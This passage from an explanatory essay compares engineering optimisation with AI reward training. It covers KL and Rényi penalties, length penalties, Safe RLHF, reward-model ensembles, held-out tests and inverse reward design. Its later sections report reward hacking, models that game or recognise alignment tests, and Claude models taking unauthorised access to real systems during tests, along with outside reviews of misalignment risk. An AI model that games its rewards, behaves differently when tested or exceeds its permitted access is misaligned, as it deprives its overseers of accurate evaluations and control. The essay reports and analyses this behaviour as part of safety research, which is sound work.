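The gain stays the same while the penalty shrinks towards zero. If the answers were ten times as frequent, the gain would be ten times as large, and the penalty would still shrink towards zero further down the table. The answers' true quality hardly changes, because a model this close to the reference model can't be much better than it unless true quality is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

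They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes quality rise without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they had two openly available reward models each score 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, also scored 16,000 shorter texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

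Random samples rarely include the most extreme cases, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that Starling would score too highly. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for the chat model's usual output. But the chat model was very unlikely to write it. A model that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model, and its average reward would rise by about 0.02. They could not search all possible texts, so a worse case may exist.

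These reward models seem safe from catastrophic over-optimisation, but light tails don't prevent the ordinary kind. Kwa and colleagues think true quality fell in Gao's experiments because the reward models' errors were related to quality, which would happen if the features that fool a reward model also make an answer worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far.

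A developer can rule out extreme rewards by capping them, but the cap can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading program whose capped rewards would penalise a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

### A stricter penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large changes in probability more heavily. The version of order 2 is

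$$D_2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

This quantity is 4.6, 9.2 and 13.8 for the three rows of the table above. Because it rises down the table, a developer who limits it also limits how much reward the rare answers can add. Zhang and colleagues prove such a bound for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

The researchers tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small reward model supplied the reward, and every ten steps a stronger reward model, not used for training, scored the results on 128 separate prompts. The small model's errors did not appear to be heavy-tailed, so the researchers exaggerated its scores by raising them to the power of 6, 8 or 10. At the power of 8, scores of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 256 and 6,561. This keeps the answers in the same order but lets an occasional high score dominate training.

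With the KL penalty and exaggerated rewards, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed while the training reward generally kept increasing. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off. Zhang and colleagues found that Rényi penalties had a similar advantage when the extreme rewards came from nonsensical text that exploits real weaknesses in a reward model.

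These are stress tests, and they don't show that ordinary reward models need the stricter penalty. The stricter penalty also does little about a moderate error that affects many common answers, such as a reward model's tendency to score longer answers slightly higher.

Reference-model penalties are only partly like the penalties used in engineering. A penalty on thin glass measures the fault itself, whereas a KL or Rényi penalty measures how unusual an answer is for the reference model, so it discourages an unusually good answer as much as an unusually bad one.

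### Penalties on length

Length is much closer to a lens designer's problem, because a program can count words as reliably as it can measure thickness. The developer can subtract

$$\lambda \max(0,\; n - n_0)$$

from the reward, where n is the number of words and n₀ is the length at which the penalty begins. It is one-sided, like the length term in *LensDesigner*.

The weight λ is as hard to choose as the weights in a merit function. Suppose n₀ is 300 words, and a model can gain 0.1 by adding a 50-word disclaimer to an answer already over that length. At λ = 0.001 the added penalty is 0.05, so the disclaimer still raises the score, but at λ = 0.003 the penalty is 0.15 and the model learns to leave it out. The higher weight would also remove a 50-word warning that a patient needs, if the rubric values that at 0.1 too.

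A length penalty could have limited the padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found in medical answers after training on rubrics, but it would not have directly corrected the fall in factual accuracy. The penalty method transfers fully from engineering to AI training when the aim is to control length, although excess length may be only one sign of a bad reward.

### Separate limits with adjustable multipliers

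Multiplier methods let an engineer set a limit on edge thickness without deciding how much blur a millimetre is worth. AI researchers use the same idea to limit harmful answers. Their best-known version is Safe RLHF, where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes it, developers collect separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, and train a reward model r and a cost model c on them. They then solve

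$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau$$

where τ is the highest average harm they will accept. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describe the training loop:

1. The language model writes a batch of answers, and the program estimates their average reward and cost.
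2. If the average cost is above the limit, the program raises the multiplier ξ. If it is below, the program lowers ξ, but never to less than zero.
3. The program gives each answer the adjusted reward r − ξc and trains the model for one step.
4. It repeats the process with new answers.

Suppose the only choice is how much technical detail h to include in answers about household chemicals. Helpfulness is 2h − h², which is greatest at h = 1. Harm is h, and its limit is 0.5. For a given multiplier ξ, the best choice is h = 1 − ξ/2. After each round, the program adds a step size times (h − 0.5) to ξ.

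| Round | Detail with a step size of 1 | Detail with a step size of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0 |

With the smaller step, the model approaches the limit and the multiplier approaches 1, without anyone having to choose that weight. With the larger step, the model alternates forever between giving too much detail and giving none. Its average is exactly 0.5, but a developer can release only one of the two versions.

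*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the multiplier approach's usual guarantees hold only on average over training, and that developers can't meaningfully average the parameters of large models. It instead proposes a fixed penalty proportional to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. The same kind of penalty, with a large enough weight, gave an edge of exactly 1 mm in the lens example. In the chemical example, any weight of 1 or more gives h = 0.5. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* keeps the multipliers but changes how the program updates them, so that the final model converges and not just the average.

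Another problem is that the limit applies to the average cost across answers. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. A lens designer would reject a design with one element of negative thickness, even if the other elements were thick enough. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment* mentions two recent methods with stricter requirements. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

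Limits can also address over-optimisation directly. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed training a model to reach a target reward instead of the highest possible one. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes and reruns a version of their method:

1. Train a language model to maximise the reward without a KL penalty, and have a more trusted "gold" model score it along the way.
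2. Find the reward at which the gold score stops improving.
3. Train again, with a multiplier that adjusts the weight on the reward to hold it near that value.

Moskovitz and colleagues used a smooth function to keep each multiplier between −1 and 1. In the later experiments, this made the multipliers slow to respond, so they stayed high for too long after the model had met its target. The 2025 version instead clips them at −1 and 1.

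Glatzel's lens program also worked towards targets, but a lens designer usually knows what focal length the customer ordered. Moskovitz's approach needs a trusted judge to find the target, and a new reward model would probably need a new target.

The mathematics of constraints applies fully to AI training, but the guarantee applies only partly, because the program limits the cost model's estimate of harm rather than harm itself. If the cost model does not detect a kind of harm, that harm will not raise the multiplier.

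### Several reward models at once

To make a bracket tolerate etching errors, engineers score eroded and dilated versions and improve the worst one. A developer can similarly train several reward models, have all of them score each answer, and use either the lowest score or the average. If three models give one answer 8, 7 and 3, and another 6, 6 and 5, the first has the higher average. A developer who worries that its two high scores are mistakes would use the lowest score instead, which favours the second answer.

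Such an ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. If each one has an independent random error of typical size s and they all share a bias b, the typical error of the average of n models is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

| Models in the ensemble | Error with s = 2 and no shared bias | Error with s = 2 and a shared bias of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
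| 100 | 0.20 | 1.02 |

Adding models removes the random part of the error but none of the bias. Taking the lowest score doesn't remove the bias either. If every model scores a padded answer 2 points too high, the lowest score is also 2 points too high.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for trained language models. With n unbiased reward models, the gap between the language model's true quality and the best achievable quality shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, training converges on a language model optimised for the biased reward.

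*Helping or Herding?* (2023), an early experiment using human preference data, had already found this limit in practice. It tested two kinds of reward model ensemble, one whose models differed only in their final training on human preferences, and one whose models also differed in their original training on text. The ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not prevent several real hacks.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with several language models as judges. A model learned to solve school mathematics problems from the judges' opinions, without access to the correct answers, which the researchers used to measure its accuracy. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the judges' combined score kept rising, as had happened with a single judge. Using several judges made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse,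 which suggests that the model had found ways to persuade all of them.

Running many large reward models also takes a lot of computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, such as several small scoring layers on top of one shared network, or a single model whose parameters are the average of several others. But scoring layers that share a network are probably more likely to make the same errors.

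Worst-case scoring transfers only partly to AI training. The eroded and dilated shapes used in engineering cover a range of error that manufacturers can measure. An ensemble covers only the range of its members' scores, and the true value can lie outside that range.

### Cautious predictions in engineering

Engineers face the same difficulty when they train a model to predict the results of a slow simulator. An optimiser may find a design that the model rates highly only because its training data included nothing similar. One precaution is to train several models and score each design by their average prediction minus the standard deviation of their predictions. If three models predict strengths of 9, 12 and 15 for one bracket, it scores 12 − 2.4 = 9.6. If they predict 10, 11 and 12 for a second bracket, it scores 11 − 0.8 = 10.2 and ranks higher.

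Another precaution changes how the model is trained. The program repeatedly searches for designs that the model rates highly but that are unlike any in the training data, and lowers their predicted scores. This makes the optimiser less likely to choose designs whose predicted scores the data doesn't support.

Both precautions can fail if the data is wrong. If all the training results came from the simulator that overestimated the stiffness of checkerboards, every model would learn to overrate them, so agreement between the models would not be evidence that their ratings were accurate.

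An engineer can test the bracket an optimiser selects with a more accurate simulation, or build it and load it until it breaks, so a cautious prediction only has to guide the search. A developer can also have people check a trained language model's answers, but only a tiny fraction of those it will eventually give.

### Tests held back from training

SimPLR ran a fast router while placing cells, and the contest organisers then judged the layout with a different router. AI developers can similarly use a reward that is quick to compute at every step, run a better test at intervals to decide when to stop, and save a separate set of questions for the end. The experiments of Zhang and colleagues show why the intermediate test is useful, because the training reward alone gave no sign of the collapse.

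A test becomes a less reliable measure of accuracy as a developer uses it to make decisions. Zhang and colleagues ran an evaluation every ten steps over 1,500 steps, which gives up to 150 versions to choose from. Suppose every version would get half of all possible questions right, and each is tested on a fresh set of 128. By chance alone, their scores would typically vary by about 4.4 percentage points, so the best of the 150 would probably score around 62 per cent. A developer who reported that score would overstate the version's accuracy by about 12 points.

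Real versions of a model resemble one another, so the effect is usually smaller than this. But developers can also make a test less informative without choosing a version by its score. If they read the questions a model got wrong and write training examples to correct those mistakes, the next score is a less reliable measure of how the model would do on questions that nobody has seen. On a related point, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the alignment tests that companies report.

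The obvious remedy is to keep another set of questions, use it once and then replace it. This works for mathematics or programming, where people can write similar new questions. It works less well if a model can recognise that it is being tested. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised this concern about the alignment tests behind Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

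Held-back tests transfer well to AI training as a way to detect a misleading reward. They provide less assurance than the final tests in chip design, because even the best set of questions is only a sample of what people will ask. Repeated use can also make held-back questions a less reliable test, while engineers can rerun a detailed router as often as they like.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

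Polanyi's pupil works out what the teacher meant but did not say. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to make a program do something similar. The program assumes only that the designer chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, so it does not treat that reward as a complete account of what she wants.

If w is the stated reward and w* is a possible true one, the assumption is

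$$P(w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(b \times \text{value, according to } w^*, \text{ of the behaviour that } w \text{ produces in training}\big)$$

where b expresses how competent the program believes the designer to be. The method has four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward as a weighted sum of features and gives the program a description of the training situation.
2. The program considers many possible true rewards. It gives more weight to those under which the stated reward would have produced good behaviour in training.
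3. In a new situation, it scores each plan with all the plausible rewards.
4. It avoids plans on which these rewards strongly disagree.

Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point for every square it crosses, and the training map has only pavement and gravel. A new map also has ice. The direct route crosses six squares, three of them icy, and scores −6 under the stated reward. A detour crosses ten paved squares and scores −10. But the designer chose this reward for a map without ice, so the robot can't infer from it how bad ice is. If each icy square might deserve a penalty of up to 10 extra points, the direct route's true score could be anywhere from −6 to −36. A cautious robot therefore takes the detour, which scores 4 points less than the direct route if the ice is harmless.

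A lens optimiser built this way might have avoided the 23 m lens. If every lens its designer had in mind was less than half a metre long, her scoring rule would be poor evidence about the value of a much longer one. But the program would have to include length among its features, because it can represent uncertainty only about features that someone has listed.

The assumption also fails if the designer never checked how the reward would work even in familiar situations. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the program ask her to compare possible rewards, which gives it more evidence than a single formula would.

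This approach transfers partly to AI training. A robot with a short list of features can keep track of what its designer has not specified, but a language model's list would have to cover everything that might make an answer good or bad. Developers can still treat a rubric as incomplete and have the model ask about cases the rubric's writers probably did not consider.

### Revising written principles

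Dilworth inspected each version of his zoom lens, changed the merit function and ran the program again. A developer who trains on rubrics or written principles can do the same:

1. Collect answers that earned high rewards, and have people judge them without the rubric.
2. Find out why the people disagree with the rubric.
3. Add a missing criterion, or change the weight of an existing one.
4. Train again, then test on new questions, because the change may have created another fault.

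The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so rubric writers could add criteria that penalise false claims and padding. These criteria might make answers vaguer, because a model can avoid false claims by making fewer claims.

Revising the objective has less certain effects in AI training than in lens design. When Dilworth tightened a term in the merit function, the optimiser recalculated the lens using the revised term, and he could measure the result. A written principle affects a model only through the answers that graders reward and what the model learns from them, so the model can follow the principle in training but not elsewhere.

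Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concerns failures of this kind. In July, the company reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in another test, where the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet. In all these cases, the models were intentionally running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

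Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It has since changed some of its practices. But it had already described both faults in the documents that accompanied earlier models, so identifying them had not been enough to remove them. AI developers can fully adopt the engineer's cycle of review and revision, but its effects are harder to predict and check in AI training than in engineering design.

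### Outside review

In AI, the closest equivalent to a foundry checking a customer's design is an outside review of a company's argument that its models are safe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how the company trained the current models, and alignment test results. Another is that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Any tolerance analysis depends on a similar claim. The report names several ways it could be mistaken, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

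In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the strength of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, the conclusion could stop holding as models improve.

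Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That version contained examples missing from the public one, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change.

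METR's earlier reviews had led to revisions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) published the original review in May with an updated version that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

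METR had much greater access for the equivalent section of the August report, including extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by July.

Outside review carries over to AI training only partly. METR can find gaps in an argument, and Anthropic can respond by improving its evidence, much as a designer corrects a layout after a failed check. But a foundry can measure a 60 nm spacing and reject it under a 70 nm rule, whereas researchers, as Cotra points out, have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Reviewers therefore have to judge how convincing the evidence is. METR also cannot stop a company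 from using a model if METR finds the evidence too weak.
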